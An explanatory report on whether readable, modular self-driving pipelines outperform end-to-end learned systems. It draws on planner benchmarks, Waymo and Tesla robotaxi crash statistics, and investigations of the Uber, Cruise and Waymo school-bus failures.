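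All these planners were given the exact positions of everything around them. Look's main experiment tests hand-written planners that rely on UniAD's camera-based perception instead. The sixteen textbook planners combine four ways of choosing a path with four ways of choosing how to drive along it. The simplest path method follows the road, and the others search for a way around obstacles. The best combination first searches for a path that a car can physically steer, checking the car's full outline against obstacles. It then adjusts steering and speed over the next three seconds to balance comfort, speed and distance from other road users. Look tuned the planners on nuScenes and used the same settings on HUGSIM.

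Nine of the sixteen scored higher on HUGSIM than UniAD's own planner, and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, with a standard error of 1.4 on the gain. Picking the best of sixteen favours lucky results, but a second planner with a different path search reached 41.0. The gain depended heavily on what the other car was doing:

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
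|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the tested car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. Across all scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those runs, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner caused those crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't show whether perception or planning was the cause. Running the planners on the simulator's true object positions would help separate the two causes, but Look didn't do this.

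The textbook planner starts more slowly, but caution alone does not seem to explain its advantage. Its gain was largest (14.6 points) where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, and smallest (4.0 points) where it was much slower.

The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered at it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't anticipate the turn. UniAD's own planner drove faster, so it had sometimes already passed by the time the other car arrived. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's map of drivable ground often missed the road the planner was supposed to take. Both failures began with wrong information from perception, and a planner that relies on readable outputs has no other information to correct it with.

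HUGSIM may also overstate how well this planner drives. The benchmark ignores driving direction, so planners lose no points for using the oncoming lane. nuPlan penalises this, and there the same planner scored only 81.6 on Val14 with non-reactive traffic, against 90.0 for a simpler planner that kept to the mapped route.

UniAD dates from 2023, and newer learned systems score higher. On the same 436 scenarios, WA-JEPA, which learns to predict how a scene will develop, scored 44.9. DrivoR, a 2026 system, scored 35.3 on those scenarios, below the best textbook planner. TerraTransfer++ scored 54.7 and DriveZero-Scale 48.7 on other versions of the simulator, but scores are only roughly comparable across versions (UniAD's range from 25.7 to 34.5).

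A better learned planner also improves UniAD. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring...*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) replaced UniAD's planner with one that first predicts a path and then scores possible speeds along it for safety. UniAD's driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 45.8 to 74.3. The same change raised the score of VAD, another 2023 camera-based system, from 42.4 to 75.0. Look's result is therefore good evidence that UniAD had a weak planner, but not that hand-written planners are better in general. The best results on nuPlan and HUGSIM now come from learned planners, some of them combined with rules.

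### Do readable scene descriptions hold a planner back?

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tests the interface more directly by running planners that normally receive true scene data on the same Bench2Drive routes as camera-based systems. PLUTO did best of these planners, with a driving score of 64.7, followed by Diffusion Planner at 58.8. Several camera-based systems scored about as high, even though they had to infer the scene from images.

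The researchers then swapped the inputs of PLUTO and VAD. PLUTO normally receives true objects and lanes, while VAD computes learned features from its cameras.

| Planner design | With true scene data | With learned camera features |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.74 | 61.37 |
| VAD | 48.76 | 44.31 |

True scene data raised either planner's score by only 3 to 4 points, while the choice of planner made a difference of 16 to 17. Most of that larger gap came from design details. Removing PLUTO's reference lines, which guide it along the lanes, and adopting VAD's way of handling other road users' motion lowered PLUTO's score by about 3 points in total. The researchers then improved VAD without changing its overall architecture. They had it predict positions instead of step-by-step movements, gave the plan more weight in training, and made the planner ignore low-confidence detections. Together these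 changes raised VAD's score from 44.31 to 56.38, well above its score with perfect scene data.

PLUTO got slightly worse when it received camera features, which suggests that readable descriptions left out little that mattered on these routes. But the experiment compares perfect readable data with imperfect learned features, and a real car doesn't have perfect data. It doesn't test the case that matters most for a transparent system, in which PLUTO would receive objects and lanes that a detector had found in camera images.

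How engineers encode a readable description can matter more than whether they use one. Diffusion Planner represents each lane by 20 points. This works on nuPlan, where few lanes are longer than 100 metres. In Bench2Drive, 22% are longer than that, and the points on a 200-metre lane are about ten metres apart. Restricting the points to the stretch near the car raised the score from 37.8 to 58.8. Two other planners used the same type of image network on an overhead view of the scene. The one given the view as a colour picture scored 51.1, and the one given 38 separate black-and-white layers scored 41.3.

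Planners with perfect information still did much worse than the best camera-based systems. SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, scored 85.1, and HiP-AD scored 86.8. Both plan where to go separately from how fast to go. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report that a similar change to UniAD raised its score from 45.1 to 56.4 on a ten-route subset. A score in the 60s for a planner with perfect information is therefore not an upper limit on what a planner could achieve with readable input.

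*Bench2Drive-Plan* also gave each privileged planner a front-camera image alongside its true scene data. If this readable description leaves out something useful, the image should help.

| Planner | Change on Bench2Drive | Change on NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | −2.14 | +1.61 |
| Diffusion Planner | −0.73 | +0.85 |
| Colour overhead picture | −2.80 | −1.19 |
| Layered overhead picture | +0.46 | +6.88 |
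| InstructDriver (text description) | −0.06 | −0.47 |

Images gave no consistent benefit in the simulator but helped three of the five planners on NAVSIM, which uses real photographs. The researchers suggest that real scenes contain useful visual cues that the structured data omits. This is plausible because a simulator draws its images from much the same objects and lanes that the planner already receives. Xiong and colleagues name brake lights and hand signals as cues that bounding boxes leave out. But nobody tested which cues helped. The weakest planner gained the most, so the images may simply have compensated for a poor encoding. The two strongest planners gained less than 2 points from images.

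Xiong and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a readable interface makes a system drive worse in practice. They trained a planner through self-play on true positions, speeds and lanes, then connected it to cameras in two ways. In the readable version, a perception module recovered the objects and lanes and passed them to the planner. In the learned-feature version, a vision network learned to produce the planner's internal features directly from the images. Both versions used the same driving images, perception labels and amount of computation. On the nuScenes part of HUGSIM, the readable version scored 36.1 and the learned-feature version scored 57.4.

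A gap of 21 points is large, but it probably overstates how much worse a well-built pipeline would do. The planner had trained only on clean data, and the team didn't retrain it on the module's imperfect output. Da Silva Martins and colleagues used that kind of retraining to cut the errors of two pedestrian-forecasting models by more than a third.

With true scene data, the same planner scored 64.7, better than either camera version. The description therefore contained enough information to drive well on this benchmark, and the difficulty was recovering that information from images. On navhard, the team's planner also scored higher with true data (62.1) than from cameras (59.4). These tests can't reveal every omission, though. HUGSIM inserts only cars, so it doesn't test whether a planner needs to know where a pedestrian is looking.

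### Does training the parts together help?

None of these experiments compares training the same system in separate parts with training it as a whole while keeping everything else fixed. The evidence is less direct and suggests that perception benefits from some training on driving decisions, though not necessarily from training the entire system at once.

Xiong and colleagues' system scored 37.3 when they trained its vision network only to arrange scenes the way the planner's features did, and 57.4 when they also trained it to make the planner choose the right actions. In both cases, they froze the planner and most of the vision network and trained only small adapters between them.

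The score of 37.3 is close to the 36.1 of the readable version, which also had no training on actions. This suggests that much of the readable version's disadvantage came from how its perception was trained rather than from readability. But the comparison is loose, because arranging scenes correctly doesn't guarantee that a frozen planner will use the features correctly. A fairer test would be to train the detector on driving decisions while still requiring it to output accurate boxes.

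When engineers train the parts together, performance depends on how much weight they give each part's goal. In VAD, the perception terms in the training loss outweighed the planning term. In the *Bench2Drive-Plan* experiments, giving planning more weight raised the score from 47.5 to 51.4 in a version of VAD that already predicted positions directly.

How the modules connect seems to matter less. UniAD runs its modules in a chain, and PARA-Drive runs similar ones in parallel. On version 1 of NAVSIM, Li and colleagues report scores of 83.4 for UniAD and 84.0 for PARA-Drive. TransFuser also scores 84.0.

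Human-understandable labels still help in training, but good pretrained vision can largely replace them. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained TransFuser to imitate the internal features of five different pretrained vision models, with and without perception labels. Removing the labels hardly changed the best of the five scores, but the worst score fell from 88.8 to 86.4. The labels therefore reduced the harm from choosing a less suitable vision model. This agrees with the earlier finding that training with image labels adds about a point or less.

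### What the current leaders look like

The highest-scoring systems on NAVSIM version 2 and Bench2Drive all use learned planners. These systems differ more in how their planners were trained than in how readable their interfaces are.

| System | Score | Design |
|---|---|---|
| TerraTransfer++ | 59.4 on navhard | Learned features feed a planner that learned by self-play |
| DriveZero-Scale | 57.1 on navhard | A camera-based planner copies drives by a planner with true scene data |
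| ViRA-Diffusion | 92.3 on navtest | Learned features feed a trajectory generator, with no perception labels in training |
| TFv6 | 94.7 on Bench2Drive | A learned bird's-eye grid feeds a planner that imitates a rule-based expert |
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.2 on Bench2Drive | A learned scorer ranks paths and speeds from about 262,000 combinations |
| AlignDrive | 89.1 on Bench2Drive | A learned planner chooses a path, then a speed along it |

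On navhard, TerraTransfer++ outscores even PDM-Closed, which gets 56.6 with true positions. On navtest, scores from different papers may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues put the human driver at 97.9, while *OSWAM* (2026) puts the human at 90.3, partly because their tables list different amounts of progress for the same driver. A system with a score of 92.3 is below human level in Zhang and colleagues' table but would be above it in *OSWAM*'s.

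On Bench2Drive, part of TFv6's lead may come from its teacher. TFv6 imitates PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner that receives true scene data, while SparseDriveV2 and AlignDrive learned from an expert trained by reinforcement learning. Consistent examples are easier to imitate, and when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran each expert three times through the same emergency-braking scene, PDM-Lite drove at identical speeds every time, while the other expert's speed varied by about 3 metres per second. Extra data can matter as much as design. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised navhard scores by up to 8.6 points by adding simulated training data.

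No system in the table restricts its planner to a readable list of objects. This is weaker evidence against such interfaces than it appears, because researchers who work on object-list planners have mostly competed on nuPlan, which gives planners the true positions of objects, and rarely enter camera-based contests.

Some recent systems make a later step readable instead. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes DrivoR, which compresses its camera images into learned features but then gives each candidate path separate scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency. The planner that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues attached to UniAD scores each possible speed for collisions, red lights and stop signs, and the car may use only speeds that pass all three thresholds. An engineer can therefore check which score allowed a bad decision, but not why the network gave that score.

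The same planner allowed a rare direct test of how a readable decision step affects a leading system's driving. When the team attached it to TFv6, the driving score fell from 94.7 to 92.3, and the share of routes completed without a serious infraction fell from 82% to 75%. But the car could now follow a requested speed whenever the safety scores allowed it, which the original TFv6 could not do.

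## What do crash records on public roads show?

Public roads expose driving systems to conditions that benchmarks leave out, but researchers can't control those conditions. Most of the useful evidence concerns Waymo and Tesla. Waymo keeps some interpretable structure in its driving software, while Tesla uses something closer to a single end-to-end network. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. Tesla's record is still too short and too hard to interpret to show whether its robotaxis do better or worse than people. Comparing the two companies reveals very little about the effect of architecture.

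### Waymo compared with human drivers

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the best independent study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. The researchers started with the crash reports that self-driving companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place, leaving 736 crashes.

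They then estimated which of these a typical driver would have reported to the police. For example, they counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes qualified, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (80 million km) over the period, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) lists the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. If crashes are independent, the exact 95% Poisson interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.99 to 1.63, so chance can't explain the gap. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers.

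Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small because Waymo only began limited driverless service there in 2024, the last year of the study. If its cars had driven half a million miles there, they would be expected to have only two crashes at the overall human rate, and one more crash would raise the rate by half.

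Newer data make Austin look much like the other cities. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 220.6 million driverless miles by March 2026, including 15.8 million in Austin. Injury crashes there were 79% below the human benchmark. The results for all cities were:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
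| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

By September, Waymo's total had reached 271 million miles, and the company put the difference at 841 fewer injury crashes (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Waymo still put the reduction in injury crashes at 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*) and the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*).

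Waymo is reporting on its own product, but it takes its crashes from the public federal reports, and its injury result is close to the IIHS one. The size of its advantage depends on adjustments, such as raising the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would be 73%.

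Waymo also weights human crash rates by where in each city its cars drive. Its own injury rate ranges only from 0.57 in Phoenix to 0.93 in Atlanta, while the human benchmark ranges from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. The percentages therefore reflect local human driving at least as much as Waymo's. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and cars without modern safety features. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. These limitations seem unlikely to reverse a gap this large, but the result applies only to the roads Waymo has chosen.

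The gap between Waymo and human drivers also varies by type of crash. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would have had 340 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo's cars had 13. For front-to-rear collisions, the numbers were 139 and 73. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a planner can do little about an inattentive driver behind the car.

### Tesla's robotaxis

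Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor. The company reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

The mileage for those months is an estimate. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, starts from about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November and uses an estimate of 800,000 by mid-January. At 800,000 miles, the rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 9.6 to 29.4. The interval reflects chance variation but not errors in the mileage, and TechSpot put the distance to November at about 500,000 miles. If the total by January was 600,000, the rate would be 23 per million.

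Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. By July, customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, including 380,000 with no monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 1 million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). The total was nearly 2 million by the end of that month.

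*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports through September. Monitors were on board for 19 of them. The other 24 were driverless, a rate of about 12 crashes per million miles (7.7 to 17.9).

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says its San Francisco Bay Area service uses the supervised version of its software, with a human driver responsible for the car. Miles from that service don't belong in a robotaxi crash rate, and it isn't clear how many of them are in the remaining 2.1 million miles of Tesla's July total. So it would be a mistake to divide the 19 monitored crashes by that 2.1 million.

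The robotaxis' driverless crash rate seems to have fallen from about 18 per million miles through August to about 6 in September, though late reports could still raise the September figure. Eighteen of the 24 crashes happened by the end of August, in roughly the first million miles, and six happened in September, when the cars drove nearly another million. Motorhead argues that the robotaxis have become less safe, because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew even faster.

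Injuries would be a better measure than minor contacts, but there are too few to compare. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that sent someone to the hospital. Even two injury crashes in 2 million miles would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 per million miles. That range includes both Waymo's rate of 0.71 and the human benchmark of 3.35 for Austin.

### How the baseline changes the answer

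Headlines have described Tesla's robotaxis as four times or eight times worse than human drivers on the basis of the same 14 crashes. The difference comes entirely from the human baseline:

| Human baseline | Human crashes per million miles | Tesla with monitors (17.5) | Tesla driverless (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported, national: one per 500,000 miles | 2.0 | 8.8 times | 6.0 times |
| Police-reportable, in the IIHS study's four cities | 4.06 | 4.3 times | 3.0 times |
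| Minor collisions, by Tesla's own estimate: one per 229,000 miles | 4.4 | 4.0 times | 2.7 times |
| National, adjusted for unreported crashes: one per 200,000 miles | 5.0 | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |

The first row is probably the least fair comparison. A company has to report every crash involving one of its cars, but the national figure may count a two-car collision as one crash, which would understate how often an average car crashes.

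A larger problem with all four rows is that the Tesla numbers include contacts that no human driver would report. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph. In another case, a car drove over a pothole at 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). Waymo calculates that in 41% of its own reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

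The ideal comparison would include every contact by both driverless cars and human drivers, but nobody records every time a human driver scrapes a kerb. For example, if 22% of Waymo's driverless crash reports were police-reportable, as for all companies together in the IIHS study, its rate for all reports was about 5.8 per million miles. Comparing that with the human rate of 4.06 would make Waymo look 43% worse than human drivers instead of 68% better.

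If the same 22% of Tesla's driverless crashes qualify, Tesla has had about five in 2 million miles, or 2.6 per million, which is better than the human rate. But 22% is almost certainly too low for Tesla. IIHS notes that a 2025 amendment brought the federal threshold for property damage closer to the police one, so a larger share of Tesla's reports should qualify. If half did, the rate would be 6 per million, about 50% worse than the human rate. Researchers could narrow this down by classifying Tesla's crashes one at a time, as IIHS did, but they couldn't do so until May 2026 because Tesla had the descriptions redacted.

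### What differs besides architecture

The reported crash rate per mile for Tesla's driverless cars is about twice this estimate for Waymo. But the reporting rules were different, and the two services also differ in many other ways.

| | Waymo | Tesla's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners) | Cameras, no lidar |
| Maps | Detailed maps made in advance | Designed to drive without them |
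| Operating area | Large parts of several major cities | A handful of cities, often only outlying areas |
| Remote help | No crash report describes staff driving the car remotely | Staff can drive the car remotely |
| Experience | Project began in 2009, public driverless rides in 2020 | Public rides began in 2025, driverless ones in 2026 |
| Human monitors | None in the driverless figures | On board for the first 14 crashes |
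| Reporting | IIHS data from 2021–2024, under the older rules | Under the rules as amended in 2025 |

Some of these differences probably favour Tesla. A monitor can prevent crashes, and outlying streets are usually easier than city centres. Loynds also reports that the Austin service used to stop at 11 p.m., which kept the cars off the road when visibility was worst. Lidar, maps and years of testing should favour Waymo.

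Remote driving also complicates the record. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the Tesla, three of them after the company began removing its monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. In these cases the software had failed to handle the situation by itself, although it wasn't steering when the car crashed. Fault is also unclear in many of the other reports. Tesla's descriptions of its first 17 crashes showed that most weren't the system's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' are not crashing because they are not running*.

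These crash records can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of lidar and maps. Suppose Tesla's true crash rate is twice Waymo's on identical roads. If lidar and maps together halve the number of crashes, they account for the whole gap, and the two architectures are equally safe. If they cut crashes by three quarters, Tesla's architecture is twice as safe as Waymo's. If they make no difference, Waymo's architecture is twice as safe as Tesla's.

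Data from more companies would help, especially from one that combined Waymo's sensors with Tesla's type of software. But US companies don't have to publish how far their cars drive. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major operator to release its driverless mileage voluntarily. Tesla's occasional mileage totals allow a rough estimate but not a comparison by city.

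### One company before and after a change

Comparing a company with its own past removes some of these problems, since the sensors and operating area may stay the same. Tesla's switch to a single network in version 12 looks like a natural experiment. So do similar switches by Chinese carmakers, but crash rates from before and after those switches don't appear to be public.

Tesla publishes a quarterly crash figure for customers' cars with its driver-assistance software engaged. Gioino gives one crash per 6.69 million miles for the second quarter of 2025 and one per 6.36 million for the third. Both quarters came after version 12, so they can't be used to compare crash rates before and after the switch. Even a longer series would have serious flaws, because a human supervises the car and can prevent a crash whichever software is running. The robotaxis' early record was one crash per 57,000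 miles, a rate over 100 times higher. This gap suggests that supervision, road type and the definition of a crash greatly affect the figures.

More recent federal data have the same weakness. Motorhead reports that crashes with an airbag deployment in Teslas using driver assistance rose 186% on city streets and 160% on highways between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Over roughly that period, the share of city driving rose from 36% to 42%. Without mileage for each software version and road type, nobody can tell how much of the increase in crashes came from the software and how much from additional driving.

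A crash rate can change a lot within one company. Waymo's cars had 34 airbag crashes in their first 71.1 million driverless miles, or 0.48 per million. By March 2026, the total was 66 in 220.6 million miles, so the rate over the later miles was about 0.21 per million. If Waymo counted crashes the same way throughout, this drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But Waymo's software, vehicles and mix of cities all changed over that period, so the cause is uncertain. The same would be true if Tesla's crash rate had halved after version 12.

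A company could compare its old and new designs much better by running both at the same time on randomly chosen cars in the same city. It would need to publish each group's mileage and crashes, which neither company has done for a change of architecture.

### Which designs have reached driverless operation at scale?

In June 2026, Electrek put Waymo's fleet at about 3,000 robotaxis, completing more than 500,000 paid trips a week. Waymo's record shows that a system with some readable structure can run a large driverless service with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, at least on roads the company has mapped. It doesn't show that the readable structure made the service safer, or that a less readable system with the same sensors and maps would do worse.

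Tesla has shown that an end-to-end system using cameras without lidar can carry passengers with no one in the driver's seat, but not yet at Waymo's scale. Electrek counted only 14 Tesla cars operating without supervision in June. In October, NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2026) estimated the robotaxi population at 1,000, though not all of them were necessarily driverless. Through September, Tesla's driverless cars had covered less than 1% of Waymo's distance. Tesla's total nearly doubled in September alone, so a much firmer estimate of its driverless cars' crash rate could be available within months.

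## Are failures easier to find and fix in a modular system?

Crash rates measure how often a driving system fails, but not why. To reduce failures, engineers have to locate the cause of a failure, reproduce the failure, repair it, and show that nothing else got worse. Supporters of modular pipelines often argue that readable interfaces make all four steps easier. The record supports them fairly well on locating causes but less on repair, because several well-documented failures came from the way parts interacted, and similar failures sometimes followed the first fix.

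Take the car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van:

| Step | Modular pipeline | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the cause | Read the log and find the first wrong hand-off, such as a missing box | Check any readable side outputs, or alter the scene and see whether the plan changes |
| Reproduce the failure | Feed the logged boxes to the planner again | Replay or rebuild the full camera input |
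| Repair it | Rewrite a rule or retrain one part | Add training examples or change the rewards, then retrain |
| Show that nothing else got worse | Test the changed part, then the whole system | Test the whole system |

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

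Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. For the next five seconds, the software's label for her alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the car's direction when the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", and that she would stay still when it was "unknown object". Each time the label changed, the software also treated her as a new object, so it couldn't use her earlier positions to work out where she was going.

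A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 7 metres sideways in five seconds. Anyone who plotted the logged positions on one chart would have seen a path leading in front of the car, but the prediction stage had only short fragments of that path.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It didn't brake immediately, because Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, whose radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

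These records let investigators reconstruct the failure in detail. A network like PilotNet would have left them with only a video and a steering command. But readable records didn't prevent the crash. Objects had presumably lost their histories in the same way on earlier test drives, but someone at Uber would have had to look for the pattern and recognise it as dangerous. The records also couldn't replace an attentive human. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the safety operator's failure to watch the road.

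It is also hard to say which part was at fault. The system kept changing its label for Herzberg, and the tracker discarded her history when the label changed. Either problem would have done less harm without the other. Fortune quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so much of the software was doing what its designers intended. In their defence of modular systems, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assumed that a system would very rarely fail when its parts worked properly, as happened here.

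Uber then changed the software extensively and told the NTSB that the new version would have detected Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is good evidence about this one scene, but not about other pedestrians in other places.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

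Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that before the impact, the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind this decision: the software failed to detect where the pedestrian was, identified the wrong part of the car as the point of contact, and misjudged the car's own position.

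Pulling over is sensible after a minor side scrape but dangerous when a person is under the car. The planner relied on a collision category to decide whether to pull over, and the category was wrong. Exponent could trace the decision back through that category to specific errors, which would be much harder in a system without readable steps. However, no independent part of the system stopped the car when the category was wrong.

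Readable records help outsiders only if the company shares them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one stated reason was its failure, at a meeting the morning after the crash, to disclose the dragging. Exponent's findings became public in January 2024, almost four months after the crash. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had to base his analysis on a redacted version.

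### Waymo's school buses and construction zones

Two recent Waymo recalls are unusually useful because they give dates for each step of debugging. In the first, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had an older feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the older feature then moved the car past the bus.

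Testing the new prediction method alone might well have shown an improvement. The fault appeared only when the method's output reached a feature that engineers had written earlier. Waymo's engineers identified this interaction within about five weeks of the first known event. The narrow repair stopped the software from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

The second recall concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

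| | School buses | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| First event in the recall report | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 |
| Stated cause | New predictions triggered an older feature | Wrong priority among hazards "and/or" failure to recognise the zone |
| Software fix begins | 5 November (44 days later) | 16 June (66 days later) |
| All affected cars updated | 17 November (56 days later) | 29 June (79 days later) |
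| Did the first measures hold? | Violations continued | Seven new events in May |

The "and/or" leaves unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the zone (a perception problem), gave it the wrong priority (a planning problem), or both. A readable interface should make these easy to tell apart. Perhaps different cars failed for different reasons, or Waymo chose to disclose less than it knew. The software remedy addressed both problems. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so the fault was probably a long-standing gap in the system's abilities rather than a side effect of one update like the school-bus fault.

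It is harder to tell whether the school-bus repair itself failed. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that five of the 19 violations recorded by Austin's school district came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet. But a delayed update can't explain a further citation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had updated every affected car.

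An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The original fix may have worked, since the car stayed stopped until a person gave it wrong information. The written question makes the mistake very easy to locate, but it did not make the children at the bus any safer.

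In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), which is encouraging, although that period includes the summer holidays.

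### What US investigators could learn about Tesla's software

Federal investigators have also examined the supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or airborne dust. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect that conditions were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

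So the regulator could describe the failure quite well from outside, but it had more trouble assessing the repair. Tesla estimated that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

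A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. Tesla took action to address the problem there, but a fix for one intersection is weak evidence that the car would stop correctly at a similar one elsewhere.

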